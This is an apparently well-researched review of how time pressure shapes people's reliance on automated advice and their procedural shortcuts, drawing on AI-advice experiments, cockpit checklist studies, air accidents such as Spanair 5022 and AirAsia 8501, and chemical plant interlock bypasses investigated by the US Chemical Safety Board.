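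The reliance score counts any change between the two rounds as reliance, even a move away from the AI's figure. People estimating by eye may give a different figure the second time even without advice, and perhaps more so in a hurry. No group repeated the task unaided, so the experiment cannot separate this inconsistency from the AI's influence. The same problem affects the 67 changed answers.

The AI still reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. More experienced experts gave the AI less weight, which protects against bad advice but also reduces the benefit of good advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that a pathologist's deadlines normally come from the number of specimens waiting, rather than from a clock running on each one. This lets the pathologist spend longer on a difficult specimen and less on the rest, which a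 fixed countdown does not allow.

### Experiments in which reliance did not rise

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Some had five seconds per bag and others ten. Participants uncovered each image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much they inspected. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time first gave a green or red signal.

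Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that participants depended on the aid more when hurried. The shorter limit reduced accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent, with no significant difference between aided and unaided trials. Participants stopped searching harmless bags sooner when they had the aid, but the time limit did not significantly change this effect. Stopping early after a green signal was often reasonable, because 22 of the 23 green signals in each block of 60 bags were right, compared with 29 of the 37 red signals.

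Other researchers have found that people rely less on a machine when they are short of time. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey that found this. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which participants answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing an AI's. Giving participants less time to revise usually reduced their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to study the problem at the start did not consistently increase it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, also cites evidence that people with more time were more likely to drop their first answer and accept the AI's.

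In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer were better at trusting their own judgement when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected its advice more often when it was right. They chose how long to take, so the extra time may not have caused either difference. Someone who already distrusts a recommendation may spend longer looking for reasons to reject it. Participants with more at stake also tended to follow wrong advice more often, which suggests that people do not automatically think more independently about important decisions.

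### Why the results conflict

People under a deadline are more likely to give whichever answer they can reach fastest. When the machine's advice is on the screen from the start, accepting it is fastest, but people who have to judge for themselves first already have an answer and need extra time to reconsider it. This would explain why Swaroop and colleagues found a large increase in reliance when the advice came first and a small one when it came afterwards, and why Cao's participants stuck to their own answers when they had little time to revise them.

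A shorter deadline can make people follow advice more often or less often, depending on when the advice appears, because reading it also takes time. Suppose a participant needs 60 seconds to solve a puzzle and 15 to read a recommendation and the reason for it, but has only 40 seconds in all. If the recommendation appears at the start, she has time to read and accept it but not to solve the puzzle. If she has to answer first and spends 35 seconds doing so, the remaining five seconds are too few to read the recommendation, so she keeps her own answer.

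The value of the advice also depends on how well people can perform without it in the time they have. The table shows that this varies widely between experiments. Its second column gives the time people normally take divided by the time allowed under pressure, using averages from the studies.

| Task | Time needed ÷ time allowed | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy of the aid | Effect of less time |
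|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien medicines | 86 ÷ 60 = 1.4 | 51% under pressure | 70% | Participants accepted more bad advice if it came first |
| Face matching | 5.5 ÷ 2 = 2.8 | 65% across all limits | 92% | Participants changed more answers |
| Luggage screening | 6.5 ÷ 5 = 1.3 for harmless bags | About 84% under pressure, counting aided and unaided trials together | 85% | Reliance did not clearly change |

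The alien and luggage experiments had similar ratios but different results, so the severity of the deadline cannot be the whole explanation. The usefulness of the aid is a more likely one. Hurried participants choosing medicines had a lot to gain from an AI that scored 19 points more than they did alone, whereas luggage screeners had almost nothing to gain. Rieger and colleagues make the same point about their aid, and add that some earlier experimenters set much tighter limits, which may have forced people to depend on the machine.

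On this view, relying more on automated advice under time pressure can be sensible. A deadline usually makes people worse at the task while the machine works as well as before, so its advice deserves more weight. But people may give extra weight to all of its advice, even advice they could have recognised as wrong.

People can only recognise wrong advice if they have some way to check it. Participants who chose medicines had all the evidence in front of them, so a deadline could cut short a check that would have worked. In the face matching experiment, the photographs disappeared before the system gave its answer, so extra time would not have let participants check it. They could only weigh their own confidence against the system's record. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched to agree with the system on 30 per cent of pairs when it was right and 33 per cent when it was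 wrong. Those who had said "definitely" switched on 6.7 per cent of pairs in both cases.

A tighter deadline should therefore do the most harm when people can check the advice, but only slowly. A developer who must open several files before answering an AI agent's permission prompt may be in this position. When people cannot check the advice at all, extra time may help them form a better first judgement, but they still cannot test the advice.

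The design of an experiment can also hide the effect of a shorter deadline. Hua and Rosbach tested the same people under each time limit, and Swaroop's smaller experiment suggests that habits formed under time pressure persist. Participants who had the short limit first may have carried those habits into the longer one, which would make the difference between the two conditions look smaller than it is.

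### Effort is not the same as time

In a trial of 2,784 annotators, people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. The trial did not compare time limits, so it doesn't show whether a shorter deadline would have the same effect.

When rejecting a suggestion takes more work than accepting it, people have a reason to accept it even without a deadline. A deadline limits the time for both choices. Suppose a reviewer can accept a suggestion in two seconds. Correcting it takes four seconds on one form and 30 on another, which requires a written explanation. With a ten-second limit, she can make the correction only on the first form. A one-minute limit gives her enough time on the second form too, but the correction is just as tedious, so she may still accept a suggestion that she knows is wrong.

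An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving some people the short form and others the long one, each with and without a deadline. Any extra uncorrected errors with the long form would be due to reluctance to do the work if they were equally common in both conditions, and to lack of time if they appeared only under the deadline.

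## What shortcuts do pilots take when they are short of time?

Airline pilots are under pressure to leave on time, and a warning in the air may give them only seconds to act. Recorders capture what pilots say and how the aircraft responds, so investigators can often reconstruct a shortcut second by second. Investigators find it harder to establish why the pilots took it, and in several well-known cases interruption, habit or a repeated warning explains the shortcut as much as haste does.

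### How a challenge-and-response checklist works

US regulations require airline crews to follow a written check procedure so that they don't have to rely on memory. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA, describes two main methods. With a do-list, one pilot reads out an item, and the other sets the control and announces its new position. With challenge-and-response, the pilots first set the controls from memory and then use the list to verify the critical ones. One pilot reads out an item such as "flaps", both look at the control, and the second pilot states its position.

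In challenge-and-response, the crew sets the controls first, and then two people check them against the list to catch anything forgotten. A crew using a do-list sets each control as they read the item. If something interrupts them, they can leave a control unset, and no later check will reveal it.

Degani and Wiener rode in the cockpit with 42 crews from one US airline on 72 flights, without telling them the specific purpose of the study. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. Several pilots called out a group of checklist items in one "chunk", and their partners answered with a chunk of replies. This is bundling, because the procedure requires pilots to check and answer each item separately.

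A pilot who is short of time may chunk the checklist by calling several items at once, such as "flaps, trim, fuel". Her partner must then remember three items, look at three instruments and reply in the right order, while she matches each reply to the right instrument. If he recites the usual answers without looking, she will hear what she expects. Degani and Wiener note that chunking makes the crew depend on memory, which a checklist is supposed to prevent.

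In other crews, the checklist exchange sounded correct, but at least one pilot did not look at the controls. Some pilots reading the checklist kept their eyes on the card and left the checking to their partner. Pilots flying the aircraft often answered as soon as they heard the item, especially in the busy minutes before landing. On some night flights, a pilot took out the card but left the light off and recited the list from memory. A few pilots who answered too quickly to look usually went back and checked the controls afterwards. This partly made up for the skipped check, but only if they had time and nobody interrupted them.

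The study does not report how often any of this happened, or whether it happened more on late flights than on punctual ones. It shows that experienced crews bundled checks on ordinary flights, but not that time pressure made them do it.

Pilots also had reason to cut checklists short because the lists were long and often repeated. Crews on short routes ran their checklists three to ten times a day, and at one airline the lists from engine start to take-off contained 81 items. One airline's checklist for the period on the ground had 50 items, while another's had 13 for the same model of Boeing 757. The airline with the shorter list relied on the aircraft's computer to report any other problems.

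Degani and Wiener also cite estimates from nuclear power plants that operators miss about 1 in 100 checklist items if they have no way to tick them off, and 3 in 1,000 if they do. If these rates applied in a cockpit and each item were independent, a crew that couldn't tick items off would miss at least one on about 40 per cent of its runs through the 50-item list and 12 per cent of its runs through the 13-item list. Ticking items off would cut the figure for the 50-item list to 14 per cent. The paper cards that most airlines used had no way to do this, so some pilots slid a thumb down the list to keep their place.

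Pressure to stay on schedule was also common. The US government published airlines' punctuality rankings, and managers passed the pressure on to crews. In a confidential report to NASA, a flight engineer described a captain who was behind schedule and rushed the crew through a short turnaround. The engineer missed several items, and the aircraft took off with its auxiliary power unit, a small engine for use on the ground, still running. Such reports are voluntary, so they cannot show how often haste causes omissions.

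Some crews created the pressure themselves. One captain repeatedly taxied on one engine to save fuel and started the other on the way to the runway, even when he had plenty of fuel and almost no queue ahead. This saved almost no fuel and meant he had to steer, look out for landing aircraft and monitor the engine start all at once.

### Taking off without flaps

Flaps and slats are movable panels that extend from the wings to give extra lift at low speed. If a crew tries to take off without extending them, the aircraft may leave the ground and then stall, meaning the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

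Before Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988, the crew thought they were fourth in line for takeoff and began to start their third engine. Within 15 seconds, the tower cleared them onto the runway, and they hurried through the rest of the checklist. Degani and Wiener report that the voice recorder captured the challenge "flaps" and the reply "fifteen fifteen green light" less than a second apart. The reply described flaps in the correct position, but the crew had never extended them.

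Spanair flight 5022 crashed at Madrid on 20 August 2008 after a delay. The flight to Gran Canaria was due to leave at 13:00, and controllers approved engine start at 13:06, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The crew extended the flaps to 11 degrees and taxied to the runway. There they found that the outside air temperature probe was reading far too high, so they returned to the ramp. Technicians disconnected the probe's heater and released the aircraft.

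The crew taxied out again about an hour late. According to Lacagnina's (2012) summary of the official findings, this time they skipped critical checklist items and did not extend the flaps and slats. The aircraft stalled just after take-off and crashed at 14:24, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

The official investigators found that the crew had missed four chances to prevent the accident. After starting the engines, they did not set the flaps, and they did not check the lever or the indicator lights. While taxiing, they left out a briefing item that covered the flaps. Just before take-off, the co-pilot recited the correct settings during a final visual check, but the investigators concluded that nobody had really checked the instruments. The co-pilot had answered from memory, a shortcut that Degani and Wiener had seen 18 years earlier.

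The delay put the crew under production pressure, but it only partly explains the omission. They were already a few minutes late on the first taxi-out and set the flaps correctly. Before the second, they had dealt with a fault, a return to the ramp and a break in their routine. The official list of contributing factors, reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, includes poor crew coordination that failed to prevent departures from procedure during "unscheduled interruptions to flight preparations". The crew may also have remembered setting the flaps earlier that afternoon, though nobody can now confirm this.

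Skilled pilots often forget steps in this way. Dismukes (2007) reviewed five accidents in which very experienced pilots forgot a simple step they had performed thousands of times. In each case, the other pilot did not notice and the checklist did not reveal the omission. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003), in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, found that 75 of 1,299 randomly chosen incident reports, or about 6 per cent, described memory failures by pilots. A forgotten step is a slip, not a deliberate shortcut, and the Spanair crew probably intended to set the flaps. They did take a shortcut when they recited the final check without looking, but they may have done this out of habit too.

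The aircraft also had a warning system that should have sounded when the crew applied take-off power without flaps, but it did not. Investigators suspected a relay that signalled to several systems whether the aircraft was on the ground or in the air. In flight, the relay allowed the temperature probe to heat up and switched off the take-off warning. A fault in it could have caused both the high temperature reading and the warning's failure. If so, the technicians had treated a symptom of the fault that disabled the warning. *Report A-032/2008* (2011), by Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, describes three examinations of the relay between June 2009 and March 2011, but the commission could not reliably establish why the warning had failed.

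COPAC, Spain's professional association of airline pilots, argued in its review *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) that the official report did not serve the purpose of an accident investigation and that parts of it led readers to misinterpret its conclusions.

The same combination had occurred before, in 1987, when the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit without flaps after interruptions had delayed their taxi checklist. The warning system, which is meant to protect a crew that has missed a check, also failed. Degani and Wiener suggest that by the time the pilots were free to begin the checklist, they had taxied past the point on the airfield that usually reminded them to do it.

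### The false engine fire

A false warning can also mislead pilots. Mosier and colleagues tested this in 1998 with 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point, the engine warning system reported a fire that did not exist. During preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire, according to Aviation Today.

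Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their commission errors therefore did not come from ignorance of the right procedure.

When explaining their decisions, pilots also tended to remember expected signs of fire that had never appeared, so some believed they had confirmed a warning that the instruments contradicted. This makes deference to the warning hard to detect afterwards, because a pilot who sincerely reports checking may be wrong. A questionnaire also cannot separate weak from strong automation bias if people misremember what they saw.

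Pilots can also misread an instrument they are looking at. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it as correct and given the usual reply. After hundreds of identical checks, they saw what they expected. An engine-fire message may create a similar expectation in a few seconds.

Engine fires are urgent, and pilots train to respond to them promptly. But Mosier and colleagues did not compare hurried pilots with unhurried ones, so their experiment cannot show how many would have checked the other indicators if they had felt free to wait. They instead varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. That pattern emerged only in a later analysis, so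 a third factor, such as conscientiousness, could explain both the sense of accountability and the better performance.

Another experiment described in Aviation Today suggests that the design of a checklist affects whether pilots shut down an engine. Only 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists did so, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose electronic checklist could sense the state of the aircraft. An electronic checklist saves time because crews have fewer readings to look up, but they may also see less of the evidence against a wrong recommendation as a result.

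Pilots can make errors of omission after a sudden burst of work. Hemant Bhana surveyed pilots at a US airline (AeroSafety World, 2010) and asked how often they failed to notice what the automation was doing after a distraction. In a typical case, air traffic control changes the runway late in the flight, the pilots reprogram the flight computer, and they do not notice that the aircraft has switched to a different descent mode. The pilots are plausibly short of time in such cases, since the new runway adds work to an already busy period, but the survey relied on them to report lapses they might never have noticed.

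### AirAsia 8501 and the circuit breakers

Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501 crashed into the Java Sea on 28 December 2014 while flying from Surabaya to Singapore, killing all 162 people on board. The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2015) traces the accident to a small fault and an unusual attempt to clear it.

The fault was in the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. Cracked solder on a circuit board kept interrupting its electrical connection. Maintenance records for the aircraft, an Airbus A320, contained 23 reports of limiter problems in 2014, and the reports became more frequent towards the end of the year. Engineers cleared the fault each time, but the airline's system for analysing maintenance data did not help them find the cause.

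On the last flight, the warning came on four times while the aircraft was cruising at 32,000 feet.

| Warning | Time (UTC) | Time since previous warning | Crew's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23:01 | | Followed the displayed procedure |
| Second | 23:09 | About 8 minutes | Followed the displayed procedure |
| Third | 23:13 | Between 4 and 5 minutes | Followed the displayed procedure |
| Fourth | 23:15 | About 2 minutes | Apparently pulled circuit breakers |

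The displayed procedure was to switch two flight computers off and on again, one at a time, with buttons in the cockpit. This restored the limiter after each of the first three warnings. After the fourth, the flight recorder showed a different pattern, similar to one from 25 December, when an engineer had reset the computers on the ground by pulling their circuit breakers, which cut off their power completely. The captain of flight 8501 had seen the engineer do it.

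Cutting the power in flight had much larger effects. Both computers failed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. The rudder moved two degrees to the left and the aircraft began to roll. Nobody corrected the roll for about nine seconds, and by then the aircraft had banked 54 degrees. The co-pilot, who was flying, then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The captain gave him the ambiguous command "pull down", and the co-pilot kept pulling back on his control stick. The aircraft stayed in the stall until it hit the sea.

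The reset was probably an unauthorised change, but the rule was less clear than it should have been. Airbus told crews in its handbook that they should generally reset in flight only the computers on a particular list. Before acting on any other computer, they had to consider and fully understand the consequences. The investigators thought pilots could interpret this second requirement in different ways. A captain who had watched an engineer pull the breakers safely on the ground might have believed he understood the consequences well enough.

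A recurring nuisance warning explains the reset better than time pressure does. The crew changed their method after the approved one had failed three times to stop the warning. The fault posed no immediate danger, and the displayed procedure was short. Even at 30 seconds each, the four warnings would have taken two minutes out of more than fourteen. The crew were also asking controllers for permission to avoid bad weather, which divided their attention, but no deadline required them to deal with the limiter in a new way.

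This explanation is still an inference, because nobody on the recordings says why the breakers were pulled, and the recorder data show only that the electrical pattern matched. The warning was a "nuisance" in its effect on the crew, but the fault was real. The pilots had time to spare when they made the change. Serious time pressure began after the reset, when they had seconds to recognise that the autopilot was off and recover an aircraft with fewer protections.

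### How often do pilots depart from procedure?

Airlines can learn more about ordinary flying from a line operations safety audit than from accident investigations, which cover very few flights, nearly all of which went wrong. In an audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a normal flight and records errors, with a promise that nobody will be punished. The psychologist Robert Helmreich, who helped develop the method, published results from early audits in *On error management* (2000). Violations made up 54 per cent of the errors that observers recorded, but only 2 per cent of those violations had consequences, such as putting the aircraft in an unsafe position. Errors caused by a lack of skill made up only 5 per cent of the total, but 69 per cent of them had consequences.

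By 2006, the audits covered more than 4,500 flights, and observers had recorded at least one error on about 80 per cent of them. These figures probably understate the rate of shortcuts, because pilots may follow the rules more closely with an observer behind them. They also depend on what the airline prescribes, since a crew with 50 items to check has more opportunities to break a rule than a crew with 13, even if both fly equally well.

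Airlines require pilots to go around, which means climbing away and trying again, if an approach is unstable, but pilots almost always land anyway. An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land by a set height, often 1,000 feet above the runway in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. A 2017 report from the Flight Safety Foundation, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, estimated that 3 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and that crews continued 97 per cent of these to a landing.

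An aircraft descending at a typical 700 feet a minute takes about 43 seconds to come down from 500 feet, so the crew is short of time. But deciding to go around takes very little time, and the rule is designed so that crews don't have to weigh the decision themselves. The foundation's research suggests that many pilots continued because they considered the official limits too strict and had landed safely from similar approaches before. That resembles the gradual acceptance of risk that Vaughan described in the shuttle programme more than an overloaded crew running out of time.

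Non-compliance is so common that we can infer little about an individual pilot from a single case. Nearly all crews may be accepting an unnecessary risk, the limits may catch many approaches that are safe enough, or both may be partly true. Going around is also risky, because pilots seldom practise it at the end of a normal flight. The foundation reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. An airline that enforced the rule without preparing its crews would reduce the risk from approaches outside the limits but increase the risk from go-arounds.

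Commands from collision-avoidance systems leave pilots even less time. These systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb or descend when a collision may be only 15 to 35 seconds away, and they assume the pilot will begin to respond within five seconds. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar observations to report how pilots near Boston responded to commands to climb. Only 13 per cent responded as quickly and strongly as the system assumed, while 63 per cent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent moved in the opposite direction.

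In these cases, having only seconds to respond did not make pilots defer to the collision-avoidance system, since many complied partly or not at all. Some who went the wrong way had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they did not need to climb. That judgement can be correct, but the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and the system in the other cockpit may depend on both crews complying. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after a Russian crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while their collision-avoidance system was instructing them to climb. All 71 people on both aircraft died. International guidance at the time was inconsistent about whether the controller or the system should take priority.

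Departing from a written procedure is not always an error. US regulations allow a captain to break any flight rule to the extent that an emergency requires. Before ditching US Airways flight 1549 in the Hudson River in 2009, the captain helped the flight by starting the auxiliary power unit earlier than the checklist called for.

Ordinary procedures can also be impossible to follow as written. In an incident that Degani and Wiener describe, a crew at Denver reached the fuel item on their preflight checklist before the fuel had arrived. Crews there often had to put the item off, because in about 75 per cent of the airline's departures the fuel was not yet on board at that stage. This crew put it off, forgot to come back to it, and took off. About ten minutes later they noticed that nobody had fuelled the aircraft, and they returned to Denver.

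## Why do plant operators silence alarms and bypass interlocks?

Operators of refineries and chemical plants usually have longer to act than pilots do, because engineers put several protections between a fault and an explosion. These protections also mean that an operator can silence an alarm or override an automatic device and see no harm result. Investigators have reconstructed some of the cases that did end in harm, including one in which work was extremely hurried and another that happened on what seems to have been an ordinary evening.

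### The layers of a plant's protection

In an invented plant, a pump fills a tank with flammable solvent. Four layers of protection keep the tank from overflowing.

| Layer | What happens | Who may normally change the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Normal control | A controller adjusts the feed valve to hold the level at 50% | The operator, within a fixed range |
| Alarm | A horn sounds at 80%, and the operator finds the cause and responds | A supervisor or engineer |
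| Interlock | At 90%, a device closes the feed valve and keeps it closed until the level falls | Engineers, after a formal review |
| Automatic shutdown | At 95%, a separate system stops the whole unit | Engineers, after a formal review |

The percentages are setpoints. A setpoint is either the value a controller is meant to hold or the value at which an alarm or automatic device acts. Plants differ in who may change a setpoint, but the rules usually get stricter further down the table. The formal review, known as management of change, lets someone other than the operator ask what else the new value would affect. A bypass leaves the setpoint unchanged but stops the device from acting when that value is reached.

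The alarm is the only one of the four layers that needs a person to respond in time. If the level rises by one percentage point a minute, the operator has ten minutes between the alarm and the interlock. Ignoring the alarm usually does no harm, because the interlock will close the valve.

Bypassing the interlock removes that margin. Suppose the operator fails to deal with 1 alarm in 10, and the interlock fails on 1 occasion in 100 when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in 1,000 occasions. If operators bypass the interlock 10 per cent of the time, the plant loses both layers on 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) of occasions, or about 1 in 92. That is about eleven times as often, although on most days nobody could tell.

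### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators kept one large unit running. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from it and exploded, injuring 26 people. HSE's investigators found that the two operators on the unit faced 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion.

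The two operators faced an alarm flood, meaning that alarms arrived faster than they could read and answer them. A new alarm appeared every 2.3 seconds on average, so if they shared the alarms equally, each had 4.7 seconds per alarm. Just reading each alarm, at five seconds apiece, would have taken slightly longer than they had. Reading an alarm, finding its cause and choosing a response would take a more realistic 30 seconds, or 6.4 times the time available.

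Many control systems let an operator acknowledge a whole screen of alarms at once, which stops the horn and the flashing. This is bundling, because the operator should consider separately for each alarm whether the reading is true, what caused it and how soon it needs a response. One keystroke can record that the operator has seen thirty alarms when she has read none. It also makes new and old alarms look alike, so she may find it harder to return to the ones she skipped.

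Operators have good reasons to silence alarms during a flood. The horn makes it hard to talk or think, and most of the alarms may have a single cause, as when a failed pump lowers a flow, a pressure and several levels. If 29 of 30 alarms come from the pump, an operator who recognises the pattern needs only one response for all of them. But the operator could silence the thirtieth alarm with the rest and miss a stuck valve in another part of the plant.

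At Milford Haven, the operators did not have time to judge each of the 275 alarms separately, however they acknowledged them. But the alarm flood does not explain the whole accident. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, display screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Those attempts were part of a sequence that lasted hours, and the alarm count shows extreme time pressure only for the last eleven minutes.

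Engineers have since published limits for alarm rates. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, gives about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in steady running. For the ten minutes after a major upset, it classes fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 100 as excessive and likely to make operators give up on the alarm system. ISA-18.2, an American standard, defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Each operator at Milford Haven had the equivalent of 128 in ten minutes.

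Both documents appeared after the accident, so the comparison is retrospective. An alarm count is also a rough measure of workload. Five alarms in ten minutes are well within both limits for an upset, but if each one needs five minutes' work, a lone operator has 25 minutes of work to do in those ten minutes.

### Formosa Plastics, Illiopolis

An interlock bypass, unlike an alarm flood, happens because someone decides to do it. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, described three such decisions in detail.

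The Formosa plant at Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC plastic by heating vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, in pressurised reactors. After each batch, an operator washed out the empty reactor and opened a valve at the bottom to drain the water. An interlock held this valve shut if the reactor's pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch, because opening it on a working reactor would pour vinyl chloride into the building.

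On 23 April 2004, an operator cleaning one reactor probably went to another by mistake, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007). Both reactors were labelled, but they stood in the same position within their groups of four. The second reactor's valve would not open because the reactor was at about 70 psi. The operator, who probably thought that the reactor held only water and that the valve was faulty, disconnected the normal air lines and attached an emergency hose that opened the valve directly. Vinyl chloride escaped and ignited within about five minutes, killing five workers, including the operator. Because he died, investigators had to infer what he did and believed from the positions of the hoses and valves.

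The bypass was part of the plant's design. If a reaction ran out of control, operators might have to connect the reactor to an empty one, which meant opening the bottom valve under high pressure. The previous owner, Borden Chemical, had therefore fitted hoses that operators could connect quickly. Managers required a supervisor to authorise their use but not to watch, because he might not be able to get there fast enough in an emergency. Authorisation was also the only check when there was no emergency.

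The shift supervisor said that the operator never asked permission. Asking would have been inconvenient, because operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios and had to climb the stairs to learn a reactor's status. When Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it removed the group leaders who had helped operators in each area, leaving one supervisor for the whole site. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought these conditions made it more likely that an operator would act alone. The Board also described operations that evening as normal, so the evidence suggests that the operator was trying to save effort more than to meet a deadline.

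In Reason's terms, going to the wrong reactor was an error and using the hose without permission was a violation. The operator may have thought the violation was harmless, since draining water from an empty reactor is not dangerous.

The controls also did not show that anyone had used the hose. Operators upstairs saw the pressure falling and probably assumed that equipment had failed. They should have left, but they stayed directly above a cloud of vinyl chloride to vent the reactor and slow the leak.

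Formosa had received a clear warning about 60 days earlier, when an operator used the same kind of hose without permission and transferred the contents of a working reactor, releasing vinyl chloride through a vent. The company retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a redesigned bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the explosion came 22 days after the deadline. No records were available to show whether the operator on duty had been retrained.

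The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that both owners had failed to allow adequately for human error, and that Formosa had relied on a written procedure to control a potentially catastrophic hazard. It pointed to layer of protection analysis, a method in which engineers count a safeguard only if it is independent of the others and they can measure and audit how well it works. An interlock that anyone could bypass easily and without trace would probably not count, and neither would the rule about asking a supervisor, because it depends on the behaviour of the people it is meant to check.

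A later incident at Formosa's plant in Delaware City shows how a two-person check can come to depend on one person. By 2005, each bottom valve there had two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control room operator held the other. The control room operator was supposed to hand over the second key in the control room, so that someone always stayed at the controls. On the day of the incident, a cleaning operator took both keys to the wrong reactor, unlocked it and transferred its contents. The control room operator had approved opening a valve without seeing which one.

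### Sterigenics, Ontario

At Sterigenics in Ontario, California, the people who skipped a protection asked permission first. The plant sterilised medical products in sealed chambers with ethylene oxide, a toxic and explosive gas. At the end of a cycle, a pump removed some of the gas, and a computer then ran a series of washes that flushed out nearly all the rest. Operators opened the chamber door a few inches only after these washes. Opening the door also opened a duct to an oxidiser, a pollution-control device that used a flame and a catalyst to destroy the remaining traces of gas.

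Operators could abort a cycle by pressing a button, which was safe because the computer still ran the washes. Any other change to the sequence required a manager's password. The maintenance supervisor also had a password for his work, and senior managers assumed he knew enough to use it safely.

A chamber developed a fault at about 1:30 am on 19 August 2004. Two technicians worked on it the next morning and finished with a test that used 125 pounds of gas. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), they thought they had ruled out a fault in the gas supply and were "eager to get the chamber back on line". They asked the supervisor if they could skip the washes. He agreed and gave one of them the password. Soon after a technician opened the door, gas reached the flame, which flashed back along the duct and blew up the chamber.

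Flying glass from the control room windows slightly injured four employees. The plant was out of action for nine months. Three to seven people normally worked in the chamber area during a shift, but by chance nobody was there.

The first pumping removed only 55 to 60 per cent of the gas, leaving about 50 pounds. The technicians and the supervisor believed that it had removed all the free gas, and that the washes only removed what the products had absorbed. The chamber contained no products, so the washes seemed pointless to them. Of the ten employees the investigators interviewed, only managers and senior engineers understood that the first pumping left gas in the chamber.

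The technicians' mistaken belief that the washes were useless explains their decision to skip them better than haste does. The chamber had been out of use for about twelve hours and they wanted it back, which suggests mild production pressure, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board described no deadline. Their belief gave them a reason to skip the washes even without time pressure. Eagerness to finish may have discouraged them from checking that belief with an engineer.

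It is also doubtful that the change was unauthorised. Training materials reserved such changes for managers, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report in 2004 Explosion at Sterigenics International Facility* describes the supervisor as having the authority to override. The password was supposed to guarantee a second opinion, and the technicians got one, but it did not help because the supervisor shared their mistake.

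The ventilation system, which served as a backup, also depended on the washes. Engineers had designed it to mix each part of air from the chamber with four parts of cleaner air, which could deal with the traces of ethylene oxide left after washing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimated that the gas in the unwashed chamber was about 18 per cent ethylene oxide. Even perfect mixing would have reduced that only to 3.6 per cent, and ethylene oxide can ignite at 2.6 per cent.

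The U.S. Chemical Safety Board named two root causes: the plant's engineering controls had failed to keep an explosive concentration of gas from reaching the flame, and the supervisor did not fully understand the hazard. A gas monitor could have warned the technicians regardless of what they believed. Sterigenics had a suitable monitor on some of its sterilisers, but not on this one.

### Bayer CropScience, Institute

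The strongest evidence of production pressure comes from Bayer's pesticide plant at Institute, West Virginia. The plant made methomyl, an insecticide, among other products. A vessel called the residue treater broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent so the plant could burn the liquid as fuel. This reaction releases heat. Methomyl breaks down about as fast as it enters if the vessel is already hot, but in a cold vessel it accumulates and can then react all at once.

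Interlocks at a pesticide plant blocked the feed to a pressure vessel until the vessel was hot enough and its pressure low enough. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), overriding them required a password that control room operators did not have. The operators still bypassed safety devices when they restarted the unit in August 2008, after a long shutdown to replace the vessel and the control system.

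The operators also began feeding in methomyl before they had filled the vessel with clean solvent and heated it, although the procedure required them to do both first. Staff could not say who had decided this. The operators did not know that, because of faults elsewhere in the unit, the incoming liquid contained far more methomyl than usual. On the night of 28 August the pressure began to rise. Two employees went to find out why, and the vessel exploded as they approached, fatally injuring both. Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

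Solid deposits often blocked this unit's vent pipe and raised the pressure, and operators cleared them with steam whenever the pressure neared its limit. This history may have made the rise in pressure that night look less alarming to the staff, though nobody has established that it did.

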